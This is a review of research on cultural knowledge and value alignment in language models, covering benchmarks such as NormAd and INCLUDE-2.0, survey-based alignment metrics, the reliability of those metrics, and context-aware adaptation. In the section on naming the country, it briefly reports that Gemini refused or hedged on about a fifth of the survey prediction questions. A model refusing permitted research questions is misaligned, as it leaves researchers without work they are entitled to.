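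In *NormAd*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) tested models on social norms using short stories. They took rules of etiquette for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource based on interviews with communities, and had a version of GPT-4 write 2,633 scenes that do not name the country. In one, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model is asked whether this is acceptable. For Egypt the correct answer is "no", because the rule there is to leave a little food as a sign of abundance. Answers can also be "yes", or "neutral" if the scene neither follows nor breaks one of the country's norms.

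NormAd scores models by the percentage of labels they get right. Rao and colleagues gave the models the country alone, the country with a general value (such as appreciation of the host's effort), or the exact rule. With the country and the value, the best models scored below 60%, compared with over 90% for people. The human figure is unreliable because it comes from only three graduate students and 36 scenes. Models also did better on scenes that followed a norm than on scenes that broke one or were unrelated to one, which suggests that they tend to approve of whatever the characters did.

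### Scores in 2026

The newest broad results come from *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), published in November as a successor to the exam benchmark. It has more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages, 32 of them African, from 86 countries. It separates questions with the same answer everywhere, such as those on physical laws, from questions whose answer depends on the country, such as the voting age. It also divides facts about a particular place into those that English reference works reliably cover, such as major historical events, and those found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and traditional instruments.

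The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions in their original language, averaged across languages. Guessing would get 25%.

| Model | Same everywhere | Depends on country | Widely documented local facts | Facts mainly in local sources | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
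| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1 | 64.8 | 79.4 | 62.5 | 70.1 |
| Gemma 4-31B (best open model) | 70.9 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 67.3 |

GPT-4o scored about 77% on the original INCLUDE in 2024. The new benchmark covers twice as many languages, and many of the added ones have little text online, so comparing scores on the two does not show that progress has stopped. The companies behind the top four models have since released newer models, which may score higher.

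The four commercial models did 14.5 percentage points worse, on average, on facts found mainly in local sources than on widely documented ones. Some of this gap follows from the definition, since a question counted as local if English sources were judged not to cover its answer well. GPT-5.5 assigned the categories and agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample. Even so, a model that can answer questions about a country's famous battles may know much less about its food and festivals.

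Romanou and colleagues counted the questions about particular places on which 23 models, taken together, did no better than guessing in either English or the original language. These made up 13.6% of place-specific questions overall, but more than 30% in a few countries. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares. Most of the 23 models were fairly small open ones, so the best commercial models may know some of these answers. But the results show that the missing knowledge is concentrated in certain places, which a developer with users in Accra could not tell from an average across 86 countries.

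Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked first overall and in 55 of the 91 individual languages. Another model beat it in the other 36, although the difference was statistically significant in only eight of them.

Scores on everyday life remain lower. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* reports that the best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55% on 232 BLEnD questions adapted to Portugal. That model is older than those in the table, and a program marked an answer wrong if it did not contain the exact words of the reference answer. This rule can penalise sensible answers to questions about what people usually eat or drink.

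### Local text, native speakers and retrieval

The most direct way for developers to add missing knowledge is to train an existing model further on text from the culture. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* allows a comparison between Llama, a general model from Meta, and Gervásio, a version of Llama trained further for Portuguese. Nine students wrote questions that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer, and 327 remained after other team members checked them. The questions do not name the country. One, for example, asks what year the republican revolution took place.

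The larger Gervásio model answered 39.8% of the questions correctly, and the Llama model of the same size 25.7%. But when the team instructed both models to assume a Portuguese context, Llama's score rose to 63.3% and Gervásio's to 60.9%. The smaller versions showed the same pattern. The extra training seems to have made the model default to Portugal more than it added knowledge about the country. That default is useful to people in Portugal, who rarely mention their country when they ask a question, but the one-sentence instruction raised Llama's score by far more than the training did.

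A second method, used in *CARE* (Guo and colleagues, 2025), is to collect native speakers' judgements of answers to cultural questions and train models towards the answers they prefer. This raised the average score of Swallow-7B, a small model with extra training on Japanese text, from 3.41 to 3.81. Scores rose by between 0.43 and 1.03 in four of the five categories and fell by 0.43 in the other. Even before this training, Swallow-7B scored higher than the much larger Mistral-8×7B, which averaged 3.06. The extra Japanese text may explain that lead, although the two models also differ in other ways.

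Preference data may not teach a model about a custom it has never encountered, because raters are choosing between two of the model's own answers. It is better suited to teaching the model which of the things it already knows a local person would expect to hear.

Retrieval supplies cultural knowledge without further training. The system searches a collection of documents, such as a local encyclopedia or a guide to etiquette, and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. A developer can correct an error about a custom by editing a page. The system can also show its sources, so that users can judge whether to trust them.

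NormAd gives a rough idea of how much retrieval could achieve, although Rao and colleagues did not test a search system. When models were given the exact rule, as a perfect search would provide, the best score was close to 82%, compared with less than 60% when they had only the country and a general value. A real system would gain less whenever it found the wrong page or none. Even with the rule, the 2024 models did worse than people, who scored 95.6%, so some of their errors came from misapplying the rule rather than not knowing it.

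### Whether training on more languages is enough

All of these methods require work on particular cultures, and training a model on many languages may not replace that work. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a review of more than 50 papers, argues that cultural competence "does not arise automatically from multilingual scale". The review finds that the amount of training text in a language is one of the best predictors of performance, but that models fluent in a language can still get local norms wrong and favour a dominant culture's view of the world. Research on Arabic, for example, found that models tended to use names and other references associated with the West even when writing in Arabic.

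The review discusses selected studies without combining their results statistically, and it uses "competence" broadly. One of its main pieces of evidence is that skill in many languages does not reliably predict agreement with a population's values, but agreeing with those values is a separate goal from knowing facts. The methods it cites as successful, including CARE, show that targeted data help, but not that more general text would have failed.

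INCLUDE-2.0 tests knowledge more directly. The Swiss model Apertus-70B learned from text in more than 1,000 languages, yet it correctly answered only 32.2% of the questions that depend on local sources. Llama 3.1-70B, which is the same size but whose developers concentrated on far fewer languages, got 45.3%. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of language coverage, because the models differ in many other ways, including how reliably they follow the instruction to reply with a single letter. But it does show that training on many languages does not guarantee local knowledge.

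Among the open models, larger ones were more accurate on questions with the same answer everywhere, but Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the gap between English and other languages narrowed as models grew.

By contrast, the four best commercial models all did better on questions about particular places in the original language than in English translation, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. Errors in the machine translations may explain some of this gap. Still, the language of the question no longer seems to be these models' main difficulty with local facts. More text in Akan or Hausa would probably help if it described life in Ghana or Nigeria, but translated American textbooks would add little information about either country.

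Asking in Spanish instead of English helped more than average with questions about Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and less than average with questions about Panama and Uruguay. A developer who adds Spanish text therefore cannot assume that every Spanish-speaking country will benefit equally.

### When a cultural fact is a stereotype

Adding more local knowledge is an improvement only if the knowledge is sound. Zhou and colleagues hold that cultural facts extracted from online discussion are the writers' stereotypes. Their view is based on the linguistic concept of indexicality, the process by which a word or habit comes to signal a social meaning. An example is "pop", the Midwestern word for what many other Americans call "soda".

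People in the Midwest often say "pop", so hearing someone use the word is evidence that the speaker comes from there. Linguists call this a first-order index. The speaker need not intend the association or even be aware of it.

Other people then notice the pattern, and even Americans who have never visited the Midwest learn that "Midwesterners say pop." This belief is a higher-order index and is itself part of American culture. People can use it to joke, to imitate a Midwesterner or to show that they belong.

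A program that searches the web for statements about Midwesterners collects beliefs about them and does not observe their behavior, such as how they order a drink. The people who wrote the statements may be tourists, rivals or people posting about culture shock. The linguist William Labov defined a stereotype as a form of speech that people openly comment on, and in this sense every statement the program finds is a stereotype, whether or not it is true.

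The search misses any custom so ordinary that nobody remarks on it, which is the kind of knowledge BLEnD is meant to cover. Beliefs can also outlast the behaviour behind them. Americans still describe "authentic" people from Pittsburgh as unpretentious and fond of sports. This image goes back to the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in hospitals and universities. The same behaviour can also mean different things. Asian American teenagers in one study used a "foreign" way of speaking both to accommodate their immigrant parents and to mock other students.

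The argument applies most strongly to collections of general statements about groups, especially statements by outsiders. It also applies somewhat to benchmarks in which locals say what people in their country usually do. A Spanish annotator may know how Spaniards order drinks only from friends, and five annotators who agree could all share the same stereotype. NormAd's etiquette rules come from interviews and expert checks, but they are also general statements about what people in a country do.

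This argument applies much less to text in which people simply act. A blog post about how Japanese people apologise shows what the blogger believes, whereas a thousand real emails between colleagues in Osaka would show how those colleagues apologise. Language models learn from both kinds of text. The argument also has little bearing on facts such as speed limits or voting ages, which can be checked against an official source. An Egyptian who writes "my grandmother always leaves some food on her plate" is reporting an observation, but a program that turned it into a rule about Egyptians would create a stereotype.

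Zhou and colleagues do not conclude that collections of such statements are useless. Many stereotypes began with real behaviour, and someone moving to Chicago may be glad to know what people there are supposed to say. The sensible response is to record who made each statement and about whom, and check it against evidence of what people do. Developers who cannot do this can at least have the system write "many people say" instead of stating the custom as fact.

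### Whether knowledge shows in use

A model with accurate cultural knowledge may still fail to use it. In an early large test of this in 2024, Bhatt and Diaz had models write explanations and children's stories for people of 193 nationalities. They collected five versions of each response, totaling more than 370,000 stories and 3.6 million explanations. Since a model rarely writes the same story twice, the repeated versions let them separate adaptation to nationality from chance variation. Texts for different nationalities differed more than repeated texts for the same nationality, and stories varied more than explanations.

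Bhatt and Diaz picked out words that were unusually frequent for each country to see what had changed. Explanations of politics for Germans mentioned the Bundestag, and those for Afghans named the two houses of the Afghan parliament. Stories for Nigerian children featured Tunde, Kemi and Lagos, but also Zuri and Simba, which are words from Swahili, an East African language. Most of the Nigerian names were Yoruba, although Nigeria has hundreds of ethnic groups. The models clearly adapted, but counting distinctive words cannot show whether they did so correctly, and Bhatt and Diaz did not ask people from these countries to judge the results.

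They did compare the texts with survey data on values. For each country, they ranked all the others by how similar the model's texts were, and again by how similar their values were. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was slightly positive with Hofstede's dimensions and mostly slightly negative with the World Values Survey. The link is weak and its direction depends on the survey. It therefore gives no reason to expect that a model with the right survey answers will write suitable stories, but it does not show that these stories were unsuitable.

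Those models are now long out of date, but newer tests, such as Arif and colleagues' comparison of two-option questions with free answers, also find a gap between knowledge and use. Bagheri Nezhad cites a 2025 study by Kabir and colleagues in which open-ended questions led to different conclusions from multiple choice, partly because models could express uncertainty or give a plausible answer that was not among the options. The review also describes work by Qiu and colleagues (2025) in which agents carrying out tasks on live websites showed much weaker cultural awareness than in simpler tests. For instance, a model might correctly explain a religious food rule and then break it while filling a shopping basket.

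Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 35.8% of the Portuguese questions correctly without any context, and 77.7% when the team told it to assume Portuguese culture. The model evidently had much of the knowledge but did not apply it until the team named the culture. The same instruction made almost no difference on the Portuguese version of BLEnD, where the questions usually contain clues to the country.

Not all of the missing 42 points should count as failure. Most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil, which also became a republic, so a model that gave the Brazilian date made a reasonable guess about the user. A better answer would give both dates or ask which country the user meant, but the scoring rule gave no credit for asking. The students had also tried to write questions that leading chatbots would get wrong. A developer can still learn a lot by running every question with and without the name of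 the culture. If the score is low both times, the model needs better information. If naming the culture raises the score sharply, more cultural facts will not help much, and the developer should work on how the system finds out where its user lives.

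## Matching the values of a population as the goal

A model can know a country's holidays, laws and table manners and still answer questions about religion, family or politics in ways that few people there would. Developers who aim for cultural alignment want the model's answers to agree with those of a chosen population. Whether a system should follow a population's values is a separate question from how well it can, which has mostly been studied using value surveys.

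### Turning survey answers into a score

Researchers give a model questions from a survey such as the World Values Survey, with the same answer options that people saw, and calculate how close its answers are to those of a country's respondents. The result depends heavily on the calculation. Xu and colleagues' score compares a model only with each country's most common answer, so it doesn't measure how opinion is divided within the country. Other researchers compare the share of people who chose each option with the share of the model's answers that fell on it.

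A common measure of the gap is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

Divergence = ½ × Σ p log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ × Σ q log₂(q ÷ m)

Here p is the share of people who chose an option, q is the model's share, m is the average of p and q, and Σ means the sum over all options. If p or q is zero for an option, that option adds nothing to the corresponding sum. The result is 0 bits if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they do not overlap.

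Suppose a survey asks whether adult children should take in their elderly parents, and 60% of a population agree, 30% are undecided and 10% disagree. A model asked the same question many times agrees in 95% of its answers, is undecided in 5% and never disagrees.

| Answer | People (p) | Model (q) | Average (m) | p log₂(p ÷ m) | q log₂(q ÷ m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.775 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
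| Undecided | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.23 | −0.09 |
| Disagree | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 0.11 | 0.19 |

Averaging 0.11 and 0.19 gives a divergence of about 0.15 bits. Researchers often use the square root, here about 0.39, because it behaves like an ordinary distance. Subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity of 0.61.

The model matches the majority, so a score based on the most common answer would give it full marks. But its answers reduce the undecided from 30% to 5% and leave out the people who disagree. The figure of 0.61 does not show this. A model that picked each option equally often would be only 0.28 from this population, closer than the first model, even though its answers about elderly parents would be random. A similarity score therefore needs a baseline, such as the score for random answers or for the people of another country.

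The Jensen–Shannon measure also ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country strongly agrees with a statement, a model that merely agrees gets the same score as one that strongly disagrees. The Wasserstein distance avoids this by measuring how far along the scale the answers would have to move for the two distributions to match.

Researchers can find a model's distribution of answers by asking it the same question many times, or by asking it to estimate how a population's answers divide. Only the first method measures how the model behaves, because an estimate reflects just the information the model has about the population.

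### The first studies

In 2023 Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) summarises their study and others of the time, which found that models' answers often resembled those of Americans and of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from a particular country would answer, the model sometimes justified its reply with a stereotype, as Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) note in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*.

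In 2024, AlKhamissi and colleagues similarly found that language models simulated American survey respondents more accurately than Egyptian ones. The team used 303 demographic profiles that occurred in both the Egyptian and the American survey, and left out questions on which the matched Egyptian and American had given the same answer. Averaged over four models, the partial-credit score was 59.1 for the Americans and 47.2 for the Egyptians. Asking in Arabic instead of English raised GPT-3.5's score for Egypt from 47.1 to 50.2, but lowered that of Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English, from 48.0 to 44.7. AceGPT, a version of Llama 2 trained further on Arabic and English text, scored 49.5 for Egypt in Arabic, but only 54.6 for Americans in English, compared with 63.9 for Llama 2.

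In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2024), Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which political scientists use to compare countries. The map condenses answers to ten survey questions into two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values and reflects attitudes to religion, authority and family. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance, equality and participation. All five models landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer as a person from a given country brought them closer to that country's position in 71% to 81% of cases.

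### Naming the country

That instruction, called cultural prompting, is the easiest way to change a model's answers. Daryani and colleagues tested it on four recent models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. They asked each model to estimate how adults would split on the ten questions, calculated the model's position on the map, and compared that position with the latest survey results from 40 countries.

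With no country named, the models were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's true position. With the country named, the average distance fell to between 0.15 for Gemini and 0.24 for Qwen. Placing every country at the centre of the map would give an average error of 0.40, so current models can clearly place most countries roughly correctly when the country is named.

The models' average error was 0.09 for Iran but 0.40 for Thailand, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries they placed least accurately. Three of the four models put countries too far towards self-expression. Claude also made countries too similar on the traditional–secular axis, spreading them only 65% as widely as the surveys did.

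The models' answers also reflected somewhat outdated values. For each of the 36 countries whose values had moved noticeably, the team looked for the past survey that best matched each model's answer. On average, that survey was older than the latest one by 4.5 years for Gemini and 7.0 years for Claude. These lags are rough because surveys are several years apart, and even the latest surveys, which ended in 2023 or earlier, were already somewhat out of date. Adding the year to the prompt did not help. In six countries, including India and South Korea, values had moved one way and then turned back. The four models reproduced such a reversal in only 4 of 24 cases.

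A position on the map is an average, so a model can match it and still misjudge how much people disagree. The model's position can also depend on how the prompt is worded. Wedgwood and colleagues asked four slightly older models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages, covering 13 combinations of language and country. They tried the local language alone and three ways of naming the country. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model's answers to the country's, compared with the plain question in English. Negative numbers mean the model's answers moved further away.

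| Model | Local language only | "I am from Egypt" | "Answer as if you are from Egypt" | "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, and GPT-5.4's average distance fell from 0.343 to 0.270. Much of the remaining distance may come from the method, because each model gave one answer per question and a single answer can't match a divided population. In the invented population above, even the best single answer, "agree", would have a Wasserstein distance of 0.25. Gemini's result is also less reliable than it looks, because the model refused or hedged on about a fifth of the prediction questions.

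The improvement was greatest where countries differ in obvious ways. With the prediction prompt, GPT-5.4 gained 0.187 on questions about religion and science. Trust in institutions was harder to predict, and GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust in their institutions and failed to predict the high trust that Chinese respondents reported. The models improved much more for Jordan, Egypt, India and China than for Britain, Canada and the United States, where their default answers needed only small corrections.

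Translation alone moved three of the four models slightly further from the local population, so a developer cannot count on it to bring a model's values closer to that population's. The statement "I am from Egypt", which is closest to what a real user might write, had little effect. That isn't necessarily a fault, because someone who mentions being Egyptian has not asked to hear what most Egyptians think.

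A model can also match a country's values by accident. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to answer Hofstede's questionnaire as an average person from each of 20 countries. The answers clustered around the middle whichever country the model was playing. India's real scores happen to lie near the global average, so the models looked accurate on India without having adapted to it. To correct for this, the team divided each country's distance from the global average by the model's distance from the country. A ratio below 1 means that the global average would have been a better guess than the model's answers. The United States scored 1.99 and Germany 1.13, but 15 of the 20 countries scored below 1, with Bangladesh lowest at 0.59. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Daryani and colleagues' results suggest that newer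 models give answers that differ more between countries.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's country of origin matters. Sukiennik and colleagues found that Chinese and American models both matched American values better than Chinese ones. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with statements from a debating website, such as a call to ban unpaid internships. American models tended to agree with the ban and Chinese models to disagree. The two groups of models differed in the same directions as the two populations, but the comparison used only statements on which the models' groups disagreed, which makes the difference look larger than it would in ordinary use.

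### Training a model on its own cultural knowledge

A developer has to repeat a cultural prompt in every conversation, whereas further training can build the adjustment into the model. Training usually requires data from each culture, and these are scarcest for the cultures that models represent worst. CultureSPA, a method from Xu and colleagues, gets around the shortage by using what the model already knows. It has four steps:

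1. The model writes about 13,000 new questions on 13 topics, following the pattern of 260 questions from the World Values Survey.
2. It answers each question once with no culture named, and once as a person from each of 18 countries.
3. A program keeps the answers that changed when the prompt named a country, and discards the others.
4. The developer trains the model on the answers that remain, about 62,000 in all, each with its country attached.

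The reason for the third step is that an answer probably reflects the model's own leaning if it is the same for Kenya as when no country is named. In a control experiment that supports this, Xu and colleagues trained the model on the unchanged answers, and its scores for Asian and African countries fell.

On a 100-point scale, a small Llama 3 model averaged 66.22 across the 18 countries with cultural prompting alone and 67.29 after training. A variant in which the model compared the named culture with others before answering scored 68.01. The highest score, 69.11, required prompts that also contained the target country's real answers to similar questions, and the untrained model already scored 67.66 with those prompts.

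These gains are small compared with the differences between countries. With cultural prompting alone, the model scored about 10 points higher for the United States than for Kenya. Training raised the American score by 2.2 points and the Kenyan score by 2.6, so the gap hardly changed. Ethiopia's score fell by 1.5. The method adds no new information about any country, and if the model's answers about Ethiopia are wrong, training on them will reinforce the errors. The test also reused the 260 survey questions that served as patterns for the training data, so it cannot show whether the model's advice or stories changed too.

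### Whether the scores are reliable

Every score so far depends on the assumption that a model has cultural leanings a questionnaire can detect. Khan and colleagues examined that assumption with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They tested whether a model's answers stay the same when the format changes (stability), whether alignment on some issues predicts alignment on others (extrapolability), and whether prompts can make a model answer like people from a given country (steerability).

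The stability test used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA with four ordered answers, for example from "very important" to "not at all important". It compared shifts in a model's answers with the spread between 15 countries' answers to the same questions, a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the options, or asking for an answer's text instead of its number, often shifted a model's answers by more than that. This is a small shift, since one step on a four-point scale is 0.33 and a model could shift by 0.11 by moving up one option on a third of the questions. But differences between countries are that small too, so a test must be able to detect them to show which country a model resembles.

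Khan and colleagues then looked for leanings in a practical task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated 100 pairs of letters for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The preferences changed with the method:

- Rating the letters separately instead of side by side changed the results significantly on three of the six dimensions.
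- Using a scale with four, five or six points did so on five.
- Casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach did so on three.
- Asking for reasons before the rating did so on three, and had by far the largest effect, on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation.

Some of these changes are less trivial than the paper suggests. A hiring manager and an applicant may reasonably want different things from a letter, and people judge differently when they have to explain themselves. The rewritten letters may have differed in quality as well as tone.

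To test extrapolability, the team had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire for 65 countries and grouped countries with similar scores. Groups based on one or two dimensions matched those based on all six little better than chance. Agreement was high only when most of the dimensions were included, which is partly inevitable because the two sets of scores then largely overlap. The real survey scores showed the same pattern, so for both people and models, knowing that a country is individualist is little help in predicting its other values.

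The steerability prompt instructed each model to imagine being a person from one of the 15 countries and to convince readers that its choices were typical of that country. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. Software that searched for a better prompt, using half of the questions and their human answers as examples, reduced the ratio to 1.94. So people from almost any other country would have been a better guide to a country's opinions than a model imitating it. The ratio probably exaggerates the failure. If the human figures are national averages, they can fall between two options and tend to lie close together, while a model has to choose one option.

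A published ranking of nationalities can depend on whether the questionnaire offers a neutral option. Earlier research had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues asked it to choose between saving a person from one country and a person from another. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o favoured some of the 11 countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" every time. This doesn't prove that the model has no bias, because developers may have trained it to give the neutral answer when one is available.

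Some of these failures come from the models. A person who considers religion very important will nearly always say so whichever end of the scale comes first, and a model whose answer changes with the order has no settled view to measure. Other failures come from the surveys, which were never a complete description of anyone's culture and can lead respondents to state preferences they don't have. An alignment score therefore depends on both the model and the questionnaire. If reversing the options changes two models' scores by 0.1 each, a difference of 0.05 between them means little.

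Khan and colleagues do not dismiss surveys, but they recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and look for conditions under which their results fail. Asking a model to estimate a whole distribution of answers may give steadier results than asking for its own answer, though steady estimates do not show how the model will behave. Daryani and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues in which estimates from reworded prompts correlated above 0.96 with the originals.

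### Measuring agreement within a country

Durmus and colleagues admitted in their study that they did not know how to treat dissent within a country. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, approach the problem with cultural consensus theory, a method that anthropologists developed in the 1980s. When a researcher asks a group many questions without knowing the right answers, the method uses the replies alone to estimate which answers the group shares and how closely each person's replies match them.

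The study covers ten countries and 12 domains of the World Values Survey, such as religious values, corruption and migration. Ten models each answered as someone from each country, under six wordings of the prompt, producing 60 sets of answers per country. A program correlated every respondent's answers with everyone else's and found the one pattern that accounts for the most agreement, from which three numbers are calculated.

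The first is a competence score for each respondent:

Competence = the respondent's weight in the main pattern ÷ the weight at the 99th percentile

The program ignores the sign of the weight. A person scores close to 1 if their answers rise and fall with everyone else's. "Competence" here means only how typical someone is of the group, not how well they communicate across cultures. Some models scored higher than the average person in some domains because they gave the typical answer more reliably than people did.

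Consensus consistency is the share of questions on which the models' joint answer, rounded to the nearest option, equals the people's joint answer. The joint answer is an average in which more typical respondents count for more. The variance difference then compares how strongly each side agrees:

Variance difference = share of variation that the main pattern explains among models − the same share among people

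If the main pattern explained 57% of the variation among models and 40% among people, the difference would be 0.17, and the models would be more uniform than the population they imitate. Pothugunta and Lalor report averages for five ethnically diverse countries (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States) and five more homogeneous ones (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands).

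| Domain | Consistency, diverse countries | Consistency, homogeneous countries | Variance difference, diverse | Variance difference, homogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.44 | 0.36 | −0.031 | −0.305 |
| Science and technology | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.202 | 0.150 |

On religious values, the models' joint answer matched the people's on every question in the diverse countries and on 80% of questions in the others. But the models agreed with one another more than the people did, like the invented model that turned a 60% majority into 95%. The models were also more uniform than people on science and technology, and mostly settled on the wrong answers.

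The happiness domain shows the opposite problem. The models' joint answers were mostly wrong, and in the homogeneous countries the people agreed with one another far more than the models did. The domain's name is misleading, though. Its sample questions are about how often in the past year a respondent's family went without food, medicine, a cash income or shelter, or felt unsafe from crime at home. People in the Netherlands can answer from memory, and most would presumably say "never" to nearly everything, but a model has to guess. The models' failure suggests a poor grasp of living conditions and is weak evidence about values.

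Half of the ten models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and models with a shared origin are likely to give similar answers. This may explain some of the extra uniformity. A developer who uses this method should therefore also run it on repeated answers from the one model the product will use.

### Lessons from stories

People seldom ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, so some researchers look for values in more natural tasks. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people and models for the moral of a story. A reader of Aesop's fable about the ant who refuses to feed the grasshopper might conclude that hard work is rewarded, or that those who have food should share it.

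Wu and Piper took plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries with different main languages, and had every summary machine-translated into all 14 languages. Three people read each version and each wrote a moral, for a total of 588. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models did the same task while playing a native speaker from the country. Software then scored how similar the morals for each story were in meaning.

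The morals that GPT-4o and Gemini wrote for stories were more similar to an individual person's moral than two people's morals in the same language were to each other. The models' morals seem to fall near the centre of human opinion. Across languages, however, each model's morals varied much less than people's did. For one story, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals contained the word "justice".

In more than 2,100 comparisons, readers slightly preferred morals written by people from their own country, but they preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every condition. A developer who relied on user ratings would therefore have no warning that the morals were becoming alike. The models also kept to widely shared values, mentioning security and benevolence more often than people did, and power, achievement and pleasure less often. When GPT-4o sorted the morals by Schwartz's ten basic values, it found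 none of the ten in 36% of the human morals but in only 3% of the models'. Gemini found none in about 5% of the human morals, so the size of this gap depends on which model sorts them.

The study shows a loss of variety more clearly than a loss of cultural differences. People who shared a language wrote morals that were only 0.011 more similar than those of people who did not, whose average similarity was 0.42, and the difference was not quite statistically significant. Most of the human variation was between individuals. The study also compares many human authors with a single model writing 14 times, and one person writing in 14 languages might repeat themselves too. Wu and Piper discarded about 12% of the human morals because they resembled AI text, which could have exaggerated the contrast, but the main similarity results held when they included those morals.

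### Alignment in a particular use

In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) argue that a model's alignment with a culture depends on how people use the system, and they doubt that it has a single degree. They had GPT-4o answer 72 two-option questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India. The model picked an option directly, reasoned before picking one, or expressed an opinion in an open task such as writing an editorial or speaking on the radio.

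On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, similarity to the human answers for China was 0.60 when the model only picked an option, 0.68 when it reasoned first and 0.65 in open tasks. The other three countries showed the same pattern with smaller differences. The differences are modest, the margins of error overlap, and India came last in all three formats, so the scores alone do not show that alignment changes greatly with use. The stronger evidence is that between 29% and 40% of the open responses took neither side clearly enough to classify. A survey score does not cover such responses, even though they are closer to what users read.

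In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses to culturally anchored mental health attitudes*, models judged the same case of depression to be more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when the text was in English than in Chinese. A bilingual user could get different advice by switching languages, and a model's score on questions about religion or trust would not predict this difference.

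Bravansky and colleagues conclude that developers should ask people which values matter for a given system, such as a tutor or a therapy tool, instead of using a general list from a survey. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) likewise argues that general-purpose benchmarks are insufficient, because a prompt that produces a suitable answer in one situation may not do so in another. Yao and colleagues collected some data of this kind with Re³Culture, a questionnaire on how necessary people find cultural alignment for each purpose they use a model for. For example, a person might want it in advice about a family quarrel but not in help with a spreadsheet.

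## Adapting to the person and the situation as the goal

People may want cultural adaptation for some purposes and not for others, so a system that treats everyone from one country the same way will adapt too much in some conversations and too little in others. An alternative goal is to judge each exchange separately. The system then has to decide whether culture matters to the request, which culture is relevant, how confident it can be, and whether to adapt its answer, ask a question or offer alternatives.

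### Four decisions in one exchange

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "How do I disagree with my boss?" Culture matters because the same blunt sentence can sound honest in one office and insulting in another. But some advice depends less on culture, such as checking the facts before objecting. That is sensible almost anywhere, so the assistant can suggest it at once.

Working out which culture is relevant is harder. It could be the user's, that of the manager who will hear the objection, or the company's. An engineer from Brazil might work for a Dutch manager at a Japanese firm in Singapore. The clues in a conversation, such as spelling, currency or the name of a city, mostly concern the user and reveal little about the manager.

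The clues also vary in strength. Someone who once asked about trains in Osaka might live there or have been planning a holiday. Someone who has spent weeks asking for help with Japanese emails to colleagues very probably works in a Japanese-speaking office, although that doesn't show what their boss is like.

The assistant's next step should depend on how much harm a mistake could do and how much effort a question would take to answer. If the user is about to send an email, a wrong guess about formality could damage a working relationship, while answering "How formal are the two of you with each other?" takes a few seconds. Asking about the relationship directly also means the assistant does not have to guess anyone's nationality. If less is at stake, it could offer a direct version and a more indirect one and explain when each would suit. Adapting without comment makes sense when the evidence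 is strong or the user would easily spot an error.

### From clues to answers

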